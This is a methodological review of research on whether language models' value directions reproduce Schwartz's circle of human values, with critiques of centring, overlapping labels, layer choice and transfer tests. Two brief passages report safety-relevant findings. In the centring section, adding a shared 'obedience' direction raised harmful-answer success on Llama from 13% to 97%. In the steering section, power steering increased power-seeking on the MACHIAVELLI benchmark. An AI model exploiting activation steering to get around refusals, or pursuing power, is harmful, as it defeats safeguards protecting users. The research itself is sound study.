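The base model has learned only to predict text, yet its directions fit the circle better than the tuned model's do. Training a chatbot to be helpful and considerate is therefore not needed to produce this layout, and pretraining is the likely source. But pretraining text includes both ordinary writing and descriptions of Schwartz's theory, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

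The circle could also come from the examples. Arguments for neighbouring values probably share words and topics, so any system that responds to words would place those values close together. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation depends strongly on the model. It is 0.13 for the smallest Gemma 3 and 0.46 for Qwen3.5-9B. A useful control would be to run the same examples through a network with random weights. Any circle found there would come from the examples, and only a trained model's improvement over that result would reflect what it had learned.

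### Directions with and without a value prompt

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* computes a direction for each of Schwartz's ten values from answers the models write themselves. Three instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered 26,334 questions that people had asked chatbots. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed a given value, and it agreed with human annotators about 92% of the time. A value's direction is the average activation for answers that express the value minus the average for answers that don't.

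The researchers did this twice for each value. First they gave the model no special instructions, which produced an unprompted direction. Then they told it to prioritise the value, using 500 versions of the instruction, which produced a prompted direction.

Unlike in *Steering Geometry*, the two sets of answers respond to different questions. For achievement, one answer that expresses the value gives advice on getting a higher salary, and one that doesn't gives advice on not measuring one's worth by productivity. Topics therefore don't cancel within each pair, and a direction may partly reflect which questions bring out the value. The instructions also include definitions from Schwartz's theory. The definitions of benevolence and universalism both mention welfare, for instance, which could make their prompted directions more similar.

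At every layer, the prompted and unprompted directions for the same value had a positive cosine, meaning they pointed partly the same way. The researchers used singular value decomposition to split each pair into a shared axis and a difference axis. The shared axis is the line along which the two directions together extend furthest, and the difference axis is perpendicular to it in the plane containing both directions. If the two directions are equally long, the shared axis lies halfway between them.

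If one direction is longer, the shared axis is closer to it, sometimes much closer. Suppose the two directions are 60 degrees apart and the prompted one is twice as long. The shared axis is then 7 degrees from the prompted direction and 53 degrees from the unprompted one. The two directions contribute equally only if the researcher first gives them the same length.

The sign of each axis is also arbitrary, because singular value decomposition finds a line, and either end could be positive. Reversing one value's axis would move that value far across the map. The paper gives a rule for the sign of the difference axis but not for the shared axis. The natural choice is to point the shared axis the same way as both of the directions it comes from, which is always possible when their cosine is positive. Random signs would be much more likely to spoil a circle than to create one, so the missing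 rule mainly makes the analysis harder to repeat.

### A map in two dimensions

The researchers used principal components analysis to map the ten shared axes at layer 14 of Qwen2.5-7B. Two components captured 72.5% of the variance. For ten unrelated directions, they would capture only about 22%, or 2/9, because centring leaves nine dimensions with equal variance. The shared axes therefore lie close to a plane. The map shows clusters that the researchers consider consistent with Schwartz's theory. The difference axes show no such pattern, and two components capture notably less of their variance.

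The difference axes, found by subtracting each value's unprompted direction from its prompted one, are similar for all ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. They probably reflect something that instructions add regardless of the value. The study also compared its directions with ones for altruism and forgiveness that other researchers had published, derived from prompts that set a persona. The unprompted direction for power had a cosine of 0.03 with altruism and −0.21 with forgiveness, while the prompted direction had cosines of 0.23 and 0.09. The meaning of power gives no reason for it to move closer to altruism, so a component common to prompted text is the better explanation. Benevolence was still closer than power to both altruism and forgiveness, with or without a prompt.

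The study did not report how well the unprompted directions alone fit the circle, which would have been the most useful comparison for judging how much of the structure comes from the prompts. *Steering Geometry* provides partial evidence, since its examples contain no instruction to hold a value and its directions still fit the circle to some extent.

### Does the map fit better than chance?

An appendix to *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* measures how closely each map matches Schwartz's circle by rotating and scaling the map to fit the circle. The score, R², is one minus the misfit, so 1 is a perfect match. The researchers ran the same analysis on random directions and on shuffled value names.

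| Model | Values compared | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four higher-order | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Four higher-order | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Four higher-order | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ten | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ten | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ten | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

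The four groups score 0.6 to 0.7, but four points are easy to match by chance. If they formed a perfect square, randomly shuffling their names would give an average R² of 0.5, because one order in three fits perfectly and the rest score 0.25. The shared axes score higher than both baselines in all three models, but most of the 95% intervals overlap. For Llama, the interval is 0.50 to 0.83 for the shared axes and 0.39 to 0.68 for random directions.

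The results for ten values are weaker still. Only Qwen2.5-7B clearly beats random directions. The other two models beat only shuffled names. Ten random directions are unrelated, so they should fit about as badly as shuffled names, with an R² near 0.17, but they score 0.23 to 0.25, and the paper doesn't explain why.

The researchers conclude that the order of the ten values fits significantly better than chance, but the intervals they give for shuffled names, such as 0.160 to 0.181, seem to describe the average shuffle. A significance test should use the share of individual shuffles that fit as well as the real order. If the points are spread fairly evenly around the map, more than one shuffle in ten would reach 0.29 and about one in five would reach 0.25, so none of the three models would pass at the usual 0.05 level. Two unordered blocks of personal and social values would also produce an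 R² of about 0.4, which is higher than that of any of the three models.

The weak fit is consistent with the finding that two components capture most of the variance, because the ten axes can lie close to a plane without being in the predicted positions on it. It is also unsurprising, because all three models are instruction-tuned, and in *Steering Geometry* even the base version of Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of only 0.24.

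### Circumplex tests that neither study ran

Abootorabi and colleagues relied on correlations with ordinary p-values, and *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* used maps and rotation. Neither study calculated a correspondence index, fitted Browne's circular process model, or used Acton and Revelle's tests for distinguishing an even circle from clusters.

If the cosines are normally distributed around the ideal similarities, the rank correlation of 0.51 for SAS on Qwen corresponds to an index of about 0.35. The ordinary relabelling test would probably give a tiny p-value, but this would not show whether the values form a circle, because ten values split into two half-circles, with no order within either half, would also have an index of 0.35.

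The restricted shuffle, which swaps names only within the four higher-order groups, would be more useful. With 20 values there are hundreds of millions of such arrangements, so even a modest amount of order within the groups could be detectable. Browne's model would also estimate an angle for each value, which would show whether the gaps fall where they do in human data, between power and security and between stimulation and universalism, or whether some values are out of order.

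## Data and scoring choices that can make or hide a circle

Abootorabi and colleagues had to choose example texts, a layer, a way of centring and a target before they could compare a model with Schwartz's circle. Each choice can raise or lower the correlation, whatever the model has learned. They tested several of these choices, and the results help show which matter most.

### Centring

As with embeddings of questionnaire items, subtracting what value directions have in common can turn small differences into large ones. Take four directions spaced evenly around a circle:

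(3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 1), (3, −1, 0), (3, 0, −1)

Subtracting the average vector can make values look opposed even when their original vectors were similar. For example, four values might have the vectors (3, 1, 0), (3, 0, 1), (3, −1, 0) and (3, 0, −1), which form a circle. Neighbours on the circle have a cosine of 0.9 and opposites a cosine of 0.8. Subtracting the average, (3, 0, 0), changes these to 0 and −1.

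The rank order doesn't change, so a rank correlation or a relabelling test would give the same result either way. Scores that use the size of the cosines are less reliable. In this example, the gap between neighbours and opposites grows from 0.1 to 1, and it would also grow to 1 from 0.001. A negative cosine between power and universalism is therefore weak evidence that a model treats them as conflicting.

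Centring, which subtracts the average direction, can change even the order of the values if they are not balanced around the circle. Suppose the list contains three identical copies of the first value, which shifts the average towards it. The second value had a cosine of 0.9 with both the first and the third, but after centring the cosines are −0.32 and 0.32. Something similar could happen with the 20-value list, which has four kinds of universalism, if a model represents them as nearly the same. Abootorabi and colleagues also subtract the average before they scale the directions to equal length, so a value with an unusually long direction shifts the average towards itself. Researchers can check for both problems by scaling first, keeping one value per family, and reporting uncentred results as well.

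Centring still makes sense, because the shared part can have little to do with values. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, the average difference between prompted and unprompted directions accounted for 48% to 68% of the variance in these differences. Adding this average to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B raised the success rate of attempts to obtain harmful answers from 13% to 97% on one benchmark. The shared part seems to represent obedience to instructions, which would obscure comparisons between values.

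### Arguments that express several values

Most examples in *Steering Geometry* come from the Touché collection. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the collection's 9,324 arguments. Three crowdworkers labelled each argument for 54 narrow values in 20 categories. According to *Will Annotators Disagree?* (2025), the instructions told them to select one to five values per argument. Abootorabi and colleagues obtained 25,517 examples from the collection, about 2.7 per argument, so many arguments must appear under several values.

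Arguments labelled with two values can pull those values' directions together in two ways. The simpler one is that the same text may be in both samples. If two samples had 30% of their examples in common and were otherwise unrelated, their directions would have a cosine of up to about 0.3. The researchers drew only 200 examples per value, so this matters little for common values. If 1,000 arguments carried both personal security and universal concern, two random samples would share about five of them. The overlap can be larger for rare values, because hedonism has only 296 examples and stimulation has 446. If 100 arguments carried both of those labels, the samples would share about 30.

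The other effect occurs because an argument with two labels expresses both values, so each value's average contains some of the other even when the averages share no texts. Suppose a model represents two values at right angles, but 30% of each value's examples also express the other value. Each measured direction is then the true one plus 0.3 times the other, and the cosine between them is 0.6/1.09, or 0.55. Drawing new samples would not remove it.

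Arguments with more than one value label help to build a circle if those labels are more often neighbours than near-opposites, and hide one if the reverse is true. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues print six example arguments that all express universal concern. One, about helping the poor, is also labelled with a neighbouring value, caring for people close to oneself. Another, about courts and epidemics, is also labelled with dominance, which is almost opposite universal concern.

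*Beyond Independent Labels* gives some idea of how closely human labels follow the circle, using the sentences from news articles and manifestos in *ValuesML*. The researchers trained a program to recognise 19 values and penalised it more for mistakes farther around the circle. If the labels followed the circle closely, the true order should help more than a scrambled one. Accuracy (F1) was 0.296 with the true order, 0.295 with a scrambled order and 0.293 with no penalty, so the order made no real difference. How often the program confused two values correlated only weakly with their distance on the circle (−0.14).

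In a second experiment, the researchers adjusted the program's finished predictions to favour neighbouring labels and avoid opposite ones. Accuracy hardly changed, but the predictions became more consistent with the circle, and only the true order had a clear effect. The researchers measured consistency against that same order, so the result mainly confirms that imposing a circle on the output makes it more circular.

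Human labels therefore seem to follow the circle only loosely, which limits how much of it they could introduce into a model's directions. But the comparison is imperfect because only about 12% of the labelled sentences in *ValuesML* have more than one value, far fewer than the Touché figures imply.

To test the effect of overlap directly, Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis on examples chosen to have a single label where possible, and also on fresh examples and paraphrases. The table gives the rank correlation with the ideal circle for each set. CAA is the plain difference of means, and SAS is the version that uses sparse features.

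| Model and method | Original | Fresh examples | Paraphrased | Single labels favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base, raw activations | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base, CAA | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base, SAS | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, raw activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CAA | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAS | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.34 |

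Favouring single labels lowers every score. On Qwen, the CAA score falls by about a third and the SAS score by about two fifths. These lower scores are still better than chance, since only about one random order in 200 reaches even 0.3.

The researchers point out that the scores for raw activations fall too, and take this as a sign that the different mix of arguments is partly responsible. That may be true, but the labels could still have contributed. Raw activations are averages over the same labelled texts, so overlap would raise their scores as well, and removing it would lower them.

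The check is also only partial, because some values had fewer than 200 single-label examples. The researchers filled the gaps with multi-label ones, so only about half of the final set had a single label. The remaining overlap is probably concentrated in the values with the fewest examples, which are also the most likely to share texts. A cleaner test would use fewer examples per value, all with one label, and compare them with an equally small multi-label set on the same topics.

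### How the contrasting answers were written

People wrote most of the answers that express a value, while the language model Gemma-4-26B wrote the neutral answers to the Touché arguments and then filtered out bad examples. The model's answers were slightly longer, averaging 26.8 tokens compared with 22.2.

The researchers told Gemma to write neutral answers using one of six strategies, such as objecting to the cost of a proposal, disputing its facts, giving a counter-example, or saying that existing institutions already deal with the problem. Most of these are ways of arguing against the human answer. A direction computed from pairs of human and neutral answers may therefore represent agreement with a proposal as well as a value. If the agreement component is the same for all 20 values, centring removes it.

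Objections can also express values. An objection about cost may express concern for wealth, and one about existing institutions may express concern for following rules. Suppose a model represents universalism and power at right angles, but one in ten of the neutral answers for each value expresses the other value. Subtracting these answers would give the two directions a cosine of about −0.20, so the values would look opposed only because of the examples.

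In the paraphrase check, Gemma rewrote the question and both answers, so the two answers no longer differed in who had written them. The CAA scores hardly changed, which is good evidence that the circle doesn't come from a contrast between human and machine style. On Qwen, the SAS score fell from 0.51 to 0.44, while the score for ODESteer, which moves activations in small steps, rose from 0.27 to 0.43. The original wording may therefore have made some structure harder to detect with ODESteer. Paraphrasing keeps the topic, the labels and the objection, so this check can't rule out effects of any of those.

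Most of the scores also changed little with fresh examples. Abootorabi and colleagues describe these as 200 new examples per value, with none from the original set. But their published counts leave only 96 unused examples for hedonism and 136 for interpersonal conformity, so those two samples must have been smaller or partly reused. The other 18 values had enough examples, so this shortfall is unlikely to explain why the scores stayed so similar.

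The manual audit judged 89 of 100 generated answers valid, which is reassuring about their average quality. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably between 81% and 94%. But the audit checked only five answers per value, too few to show whether bad answers are concentrated in particular values. Most of the invalid answers were too close to the human answer, which would weaken a direction and tend to hide a circle. The audit could also have accepted answers that appealed to some other value, and those are the most likely to create a false opposition.

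### The target

The ideal circle in *Steering Geometry* puts 20 values exactly 18 degrees apart, but human values are unevenly spaced. A model that matched people perfectly would therefore lose some points, though a rough calculation suggests it wouldn't lose many. If the 20 values formed two arcs of ten, with 14 degrees between neighbours and 54 degrees between the arcs, the cosines would still have a linear correlation of 0.94 with the ideal circle. With 10 degrees between neighbours and 90 degrees between the arcs, the correlation would be 0.78. The best linear correlation in the study's main results is 0.51, so uneven spacing can't explain most of the shortfall.

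Small differences in order matter even less. Lists of the refined values differ on which kind of benevolence comes first, but swapping two neighbouring values on a perfect circle of 20 lowers the linear correlation by only about 0.01.

The twentieth value, objectivity, is harder to defend as part of a standard based on human data. The researchers who added it placed it between tolerance and self-direction of thought by comparing it with other lists of values. The questionnaire for the refined theory covers only the other 19. Objectivity is in 19 of the 190 pairs, so a model that placed it near achievement, for example, would lose points without contradicting any human data. Rerunning the analysis without objectivity would be easy.

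With objectivity gone, researchers could also replace the ideal circle with correlations from people's answers, as Pellert and colleagues did for embeddings. A model would then score higher for reproducing the gaps and exceptions in those answers. But the scores would also reflect the questionnaire's noise and wording effects, so it makes sense to report the comparison with the ideal circle too. People's judgements of what the values mean might be an even fairer target, because the directions come from texts that express values, not from ratings of how important the values are.

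Some researchers also adjust the observed map to fit the target before scoring it. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023), for example, rotated a map of the value words in ChatGPT's output to best match Schwartz's layout. Such a score needs to be compared with scores from shuffled maps, each also rotated to its best match.

### The layer

Testing dozens of layers in a model gives researchers dozens of chances to find a circle. If each of 32 layers arranged the 20 values in a perfect circle but in an independent random order, the best layer's correlation with the predicted circle would still average about 0.24. Neighbouring layers in real models resemble each other, so picking the best layer would raise the correlation by less, but it would still favour the theory.

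Abootorabi and colleagues avoided this by choosing the layer where the two kinds of answer separate most clearly, which was layer 15 for the base version of Qwen3.5-9B. This rule can't favour the theory directly, but because people wrote one kind of answer and a machine wrote the other, the separation may be clearest where the model best distinguishes human from machine prose. If values are better organised at another layer, using this rule would hide part of the circle.

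*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* used another rule, choosing the layer where adding value directions raised questionnaire scores most, averaged over ten strengths. The layer that works best for changing answers may not be a good one for comparing values. Either kind of rule can also lead to different layers for a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which makes it harder to tell whether training changed the geometry or only moved it to another layer.

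Testing every model at the same relative depth avoids some of these problems. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested three sizes of Gemma 2, each with and without instruction tuning, always two thirds of the way through the layers. The researchers stated in advance that, to pass, a model's emotion directions had to match human ratings of pleasantness and arousal better than chance over 5,000 shuffles, and had to match arousal less closely than pleasantness. All six versions passed. Studies of values could use the same design and also plot the score at every layer, so that readers can see whether the chosen layer is typical.

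### Language models as labellers

Many studies use one language model to label texts and then look for a circle in the labels, or in another model's activations for the labelled texts. Any circle they find may come from the labeller. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of labelling on 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The study gave 20 models the names of the values without definitions and asked which three best matched each text.

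The models' first choice was right 68% of the time. Of the mistakes, 50.9% went to a neighbour of the right value and 6.4% to its opposite. If each model had kept its general preference for certain labels but otherwise made mistakes at random, these figures would have been 24.4% and 10.8%. The models therefore confuse neighbouring values more than distant ones, as expected if the values form a circle.

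This is a problem for anyone who uses the labels as data, because the mistakes can make a circle appear where there is none. Suppose ten values have directions at right angles to each other, so there is no circle, and a labeller makes mistakes at these rates. Each value's average will then include some texts that belong to its neighbours. If the mistakes are symmetrical, neighbouring directions will have a cosine of about 0.23, and all other pairs will have a cosine between 0.07 and 0.09. With no other noise, these small differences would still follow the predicted order at every step, so the correspondence index would be 1, its maximum.

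In practice, models' labelling errors are far from symmetrical. The models labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9% of the benevolence texts as universalism. Such errors would pull the benevolence direction towards universalism, because many of the texts labelled benevolence would really be about universalism. The universalism direction would stay mostly unchanged. Error rates also differ greatly between models. One coding model labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. Using several labellers would show how much of a circle depends on which model labels the texts.

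Human labels are better but still have this problem. When two people labelled each of these texts independently, they chose the same value 62.4% of the time. Some texts fall between two values, and forcing a single choice will produce errors between neighbouring values whoever does the labelling. Automatic labels are much less accurate for a list of 19 values. The best system compared in *Human Values in a Single Sentence* (Yeste and Rosso, 2026) had an average F1 of 0.33, and language models with 7 to 9 billion weights did worse.

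Telling a labeller about the circle can also make its labels more circular without making them more accurate. *Beyond Independent Labels* gave Qwen2.5-72B definitions of the 19 values, and in a second run also described their circular order. With the description, the model assigned 1.50 labels per sentence instead of 1.07, and its mistakes were slightly more consistent with the circle, but its accuracy fell a little.

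In *Value Faces*, the correlation between values in people's chats fell steadily with distance around the circle, but the labelling method may have contributed to this pattern. The researchers told their labeller, Gemma 3 27B, to act as a specialist in Schwartz's theory, and it rated all ten values in a single reply. Because the chats were private, the researchers checked the labels by asking the 18 participants, rather than outside annotators, whether they showed more of a value in one relationship than in another. The comparisons were ones where the system had found large differences, and participants agreed with its direction in 71% of non-neutral answers. This supports the ratings of individual values, but it doesn't show whether the correlations between values come from the chats or the labeller.

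The unprompted directions in *Dual Mechanisms* are less exposed to this problem, because the labeller judged one value at a time and nearly always agreed with people. Checking whether its mistakes fall mainly on neighbouring values would still be useful.

### A protocol for separating a learned circle from a built-in one

A study could rule out most of these explanations with the following steps:

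1. Before computing any similarities, write down the list of values, their order, the layer, the method of centring and the score. Report the uncentred result too.
2. Use each text for one value only, and keep only texts that several people independently gave the same single label. Don't tell these annotators about the circle. Have the same writer, human or machine, produce both answers to a question, and check whether the neutral answers appeal to any other value.
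3. Shuffle the labels on the texts and rerun the whole pipeline, including the sampling, the choice of layer (if a rule selects it), the directions, the centring and the score. Repeat this about 1,000 times.
4. Run the same texts through a network with the same design and random weights. Then compute the directions from the model's token embeddings, the vectors it assigns to words and pieces of words before its first layer.
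5. If a language model labels any of the texts, give it a false circular order in one run and no order in another.
6. Repeat everything on new texts and on a model from a different family, without changing any of the choices.

The usual relabelling test shuffles only the names on a finished similarity matrix, so the matrix will pass if overlapping labels have already produced a circle in the right order. Shuffling the labels among the texts before the matrix is built gives each text a label unrelated to its content, so a score that stays high must come from the procedure.

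When existing data has several labels per text, the shuffle should give each argument the complete set of labels from another argument with the same number of labels. The same values then appear together as often as before, and their samples share about as many texts, but the labels no longer describe the arguments. Any circle that remains comes from shared examples or from later steps in the analysis. For a difference of means, this takes little extra computation, because the researcher computes the activations once and only has to average them again. The shuffle can't detect the effect of arguments that really do express two values, so the second step is also necessary.

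Of the two baselines in the fourth step, the network with random weights has learned nothing, so any circle in it must come from the texts. The other, token embeddings, is part of what the model learned but represents words without their context. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) found that much of the geometry of emotions in Gemma 2 27B was already present in the token embeddings. Before any layer had run, the correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for pleasantness but only 0.18 for arousal. The correlation for arousal rose to 0.67 by layer 31, so the layers added most of that dimension. A similar comparison for values would show whether the circle comes mostly from which words people use, or whether the model has to combine words to produce it.

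A learned circle should score higher than nearly all the shuffled runs and clearly higher than the random network. It should also appear when each text has only one value, and keep Schwartz's order when the labeller has been given a false order. If the score drops to the level of the shuffled runs when each text has only one value, the circle probably comes from overlapping labels. If the random network scores as high as the trained model, the circle comes from the wording or topics of the texts.

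## Whether steering one value moves its neighbours

Value directions can form a circle without affecting what a model writes, because later layers may not use the differences between them. Researchers can test for an effect by steering the model towards one value. If the model's answers depend on its value directions, and those directions form a circle, steering it towards benevolence should also raise universalism and lower power in its answers.

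Psychologists have run similar experiments to change people's values directly. *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, a review of such experiments, describes one in which bicultural participants saw ten pictures of either Western or Chinese culture. The Western pictures raised openness and self-enhancement by 0.40 standard deviations, and the Chinese ones raised self-transcendence and conservation by 0.43. Each figure covers half the circle, so the results don't show whether nearby values moved together more than distant ones.

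### Steering towards each of 20 values

Abootorabi and colleagues ran this test with all seven of their steering methods on the base versions of Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They steered the model towards one value and gave it questions about another, each with one answer that expressed the second value and one that was neutral. They then measured how much steering raised the share of questions on which the model chose the answer expressing the value. Pairing each of the 20 values with the 19 others gives 380 results per method.

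Some steering directions raise nearly every value, and some values are easy to raise in any direction. The researchers therefore subtracted the average for each steered value and the average for each tested value. The remainder shows whether a particular pair moves together more than usual.

This step can also make a value appear to fall when it only rose less than average. Suppose steering towards power raises achievement by 12 percentage points, universalism by 2, and all other values by 7 on average. Subtracting the average rise of 7 leaves +5 for achievement and −5 for universalism, although universalism rose. The researchers conclude that steering suppresses opposing values, but they can't tell from these scores whether those values fell or just rose less than others.

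They compared the remainders with Schwartz's theory in two main ways:

- Continuous transfer fidelity multiplies each remainder by the cosine of the angle between the two values on the ideal circle, then averages over all 380. If remainders ran smoothly from about +5 points for neighbours to −5 for opposites, the score would be about 2.4. A method with stronger effects gets a higher score.
- Hierarchical transfer fidelity is the rank correlation between the remainders and closeness in the four-level grouping of values that the researchers also used to score the vectors. Only the order of the remainders matters, so strong effects bring no advantage.

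On Qwen, gains on the target value ranged from 5.5 points for COLD-Steer to 11.7 for CAA, with the other five methods between 8.9 and 10.0. The seven methods differed much more in their effects on other values. The four that derive a direction from differences between activations (CAA, SAS, SphericalSteer and ODESteer) raised neighbours relative to opposites. The three that search for a vector based on its effect on the output (OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer) scored near zero on both measures.

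An appendix reports a third score, which averages the remainders at each of the ten distances around the circle and checks whether the averages fall steadily. A score of 1 means each average is lower than the one before. On Qwen, OPT scored 0.08, COLD-Steer 0.12, BiPO 0.20 and ODESteer 0.33, and the best method scored 0.83. On Llama, the first four methods scored between 0.43 and 0.99, and the other three scored below zero. If the ten averages were in random order, the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.33, so ODESteer's score on Qwen could easily be chance, but 0.83 and 0.99 are unlikely to be.

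Each result rests on only 20 held-out questions, a tenth of the 200 examples for each value, so accuracy changes in steps of 5 points. If steering changes one answer in five, a single result has a standard error of about 10 points. Averaging over many pairs removes much of this noise, but the data can't show whether one particular pair, such as power and universalism, behaves as the theory predicts.

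### Does a better circle predict better transfer?

Abootorabi and colleagues pooled the seven methods on both models, 14 cases in all, and asked what best predicts transfer. Fit to the circle had a rank correlation of 0.84 with continuous transfer fidelity, compared with 0.78 for the gain on the target value. For hierarchical transfer fidelity, the advantage of fit to the circle was larger, at 0.18. They conclude that methods that preserve Schwartz's structure in their vectors also reproduce it in behaviour.

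The difference of 0.06 is well within chance. Fit and gain correlate at 0.82 in the published figures, so 14 cases can hardly separate them. The difference of 0.18 is harder to dismiss, particularly because the hierarchical score doesn't reward strong effects, which are likely to accompany large gains. But the 14 cases are not independent, since SphericalSteer starts from the CAA direction and every method appears twice.

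Most of the 0.84 correlation could also come from the contrast between the two kinds of method. The six cases that use OPT, BiPO or COLD-Steer have the six lowest scores for geometric fit. If they also had the six lowest transfer scores, the correlation would be about 0.74 even if fit and transfer were unrelated within each group. Any of the many other differences between the two kinds of method could then explain the transfer. A better test would keep the method fixed and measure transfer in different models. The researchers already have CAA directions for 14 base models.

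### Vectors and questions from the same arguments

The transfer test is less independent of the geometry than it looks, because the directions and the test questions come from the same dataset, with the same labels. Adding the benevolence direction to the activations also moves them along any direction that has a positive cosine with it. If its cosine with the universalism direction is 0.55, each unit of steering towards benevolence moves the activations 0.55 units towards universalism. If the universalism direction raises universalism answers, some transfer is almost automatic. To a first approximation, the table of transfers is therefore the table of cosines, and subtracting row and column averages has roughly the same effect as centring the vectors.

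Arguments with several labels can therefore produce a circle in the test results as well as in the vectors. Suppose 30% of the universalism questions also express benevolence, and steering towards benevolence makes the model choose such answers 10 percentage points more often. The universalism score then rises by 3 points even if the model treats the two values as unrelated. The same argument could also be a training example for one value and a test question for another, unless the researchers excluded such cases. They checked the geometry using examples that favour single labels, but did not check the transfer this way.

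Shared labels can't be the whole explanation, because OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer used the same examples and labels but showed little or no transfer along the circle. This is possibly because their vectors raise all values about equally, for instance by favouring answers that support a proposal over answers that object to it. Subtracting the averages would remove such an effect, but the results before subtraction would show whether it occurred.

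Evidence is more convincing when directions are built on one kind of text and tested on another. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) did this with 14 models in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*. They computed directions for five moral concerns from short scenarios, then steered the models along a contrast between care and fairness on one side and loyalty, authority and sanctity on the other. The models answered a 21-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire and one question about political ideology. In 76% of the 84 combinations of model and outcome, the answers moved in the predicted direction, compared with the 50% expected from random movement. The 84 results aren't independent, since the models are seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned versions. The test also used only one contrast, so it can support a broad opposition between values but not an order around the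 circle.

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* provides a second outside check using MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that measures power-seeking and ethical violations. The paper derives its steering directions from answers to chatbot users. Steering Qwen2.5-7B towards power increased both measures, and steering it towards benevolence reduced both. The drop in power-seeking under benevolence steering is a real cross-value effect, since the two values are nearly opposite on the circle. But a model steered towards kindness might avoid many kinds of bad behaviour, so this result doesn't require a circle either.

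Transfer can also be stronger in one direction than the other. A table of cosines can't represent this, because the cosine between two values is the same in both directions. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) steered models towards two values at once, at several strengths. Opposed values traded off, but often unequally, with conformity dominating hedonism. When universalism was set high and benevolence low, the positive setting usually had the stronger effect and pulled benevolence back towards neutral. The transfer scores of Abootorabi and colleagues give both directions of a pair the same predicted value, so they can't credit or penalise a method for such differences.

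### Causal graphs of values

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used interventions to infer which values affect which others, without assuming that values form a circle. They tested two small instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B and Llama3-8B, on yes-or-no questions about 17 values. They gave each model 100 roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and also tested it without a role. In each of these 101 conditions, they amplified 25 sparse features a hundredfold, one at a time, which produced 2,525 sets of scores per model.

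The researchers then applied the Peter-Clark algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of values. It removes a link if the two values are unrelated once other values are held constant, then works out the direction of some of the remaining links. The researchers compared the resulting graph, which has arrows from one value to another, with a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory.

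The graphs were tested on 25 new roles and new questions. When a value changed, the test measured how often the values downstream of it in the graph also changed, and how often the other values did.

| Model and intervention | Model's graph: downstream values | Model's graph: other values | Reference graph: downstream values | Reference graph: other values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
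| Gemma, sparse feature | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Llama, role | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama, sparse feature | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The models' own graphs predicted changes in all four settings, though the margin was only 6 points for Gemma with sparse features. A graph with no information would give about the same number in both columns, and the reference graph did worse than that. Kang and colleagues conclude that these models' value structures still differ from human ones.

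That conclusion depends on a reference graph that contains no human data. The researchers told GPT-4o to draw it using Schwartz's theory and common sense. Most of the 17 values, such as resilience, social cynicism and uncertainty avoidance, are not on Schwartz's list, and his theory doesn't specify which values cause others to change. The test also counts any change as a success, so a value that rises when the theory predicts a fall still counts in the graph's favour. The low scores therefore show that GPT-4o's graph predicts these models badly, but they don't show that the models differ from people.

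The arrows in the models' own graphs are also hard to interpret as effects of one value on another. The basic Peter-Clark algorithm assumes that no unmeasured cause affects several variables at once, but a role is such a cause. Telling a model that it is a nurse could raise both empathy and resilience without either affecting the other. In Gemma, a role changed 14.6 of the 17 values on average. A sparse feature changed only 4.3, but most sparse features still affect several values directly. The graphs can be useful for predicting side effects even if they are not causal.

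### From abstract statements to decisions

A circle of value directions would be little evidence about a model's decisions if each direction worked only on the kind of text that produced it. In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested how well directions carry over to other kinds of text in six models with 3 to 9 billion weights. Their ten values differ from Schwartz's ten and include patriotism, equality, individualism, curiosity and rest. For each value, they trained a probe, which is a simple linear detector, on explanations of abstract statements about that value. They then applied every probe to stories about concrete events and to the models' reasoning about decisions.

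In all six models, the probes gave higher scores to texts about their own value than to texts about the other nine, even when the texts were concrete. Adding a probe's direction to the activations also changed what the models judged relevant to the value and which of two actions they chose. It didn't change their judgements of abstract statements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that abstract values may work as stable anchors. A simpler explanation is that the models were already nearly certain about the abstract texts, which left little room for change. For the concrete texts, the researchers had removed the cases where the model was nearly certain.

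The study makes it more plausible that value directions affect decisions, but it hardly tests relations between values, because the researchers steered each value and measured the effect only on that value. They also applied every probe to every value's texts, but used the scores only to check that each probe responds most to its own value. The same scores could show whether, for example, the patriotism probe responds more to cooperation than to individualism. Measuring all ten values after steering each one would turn the experiment into a transfer test, with directions and questions from different kinds of text.

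### When geometry and behaviour disagree

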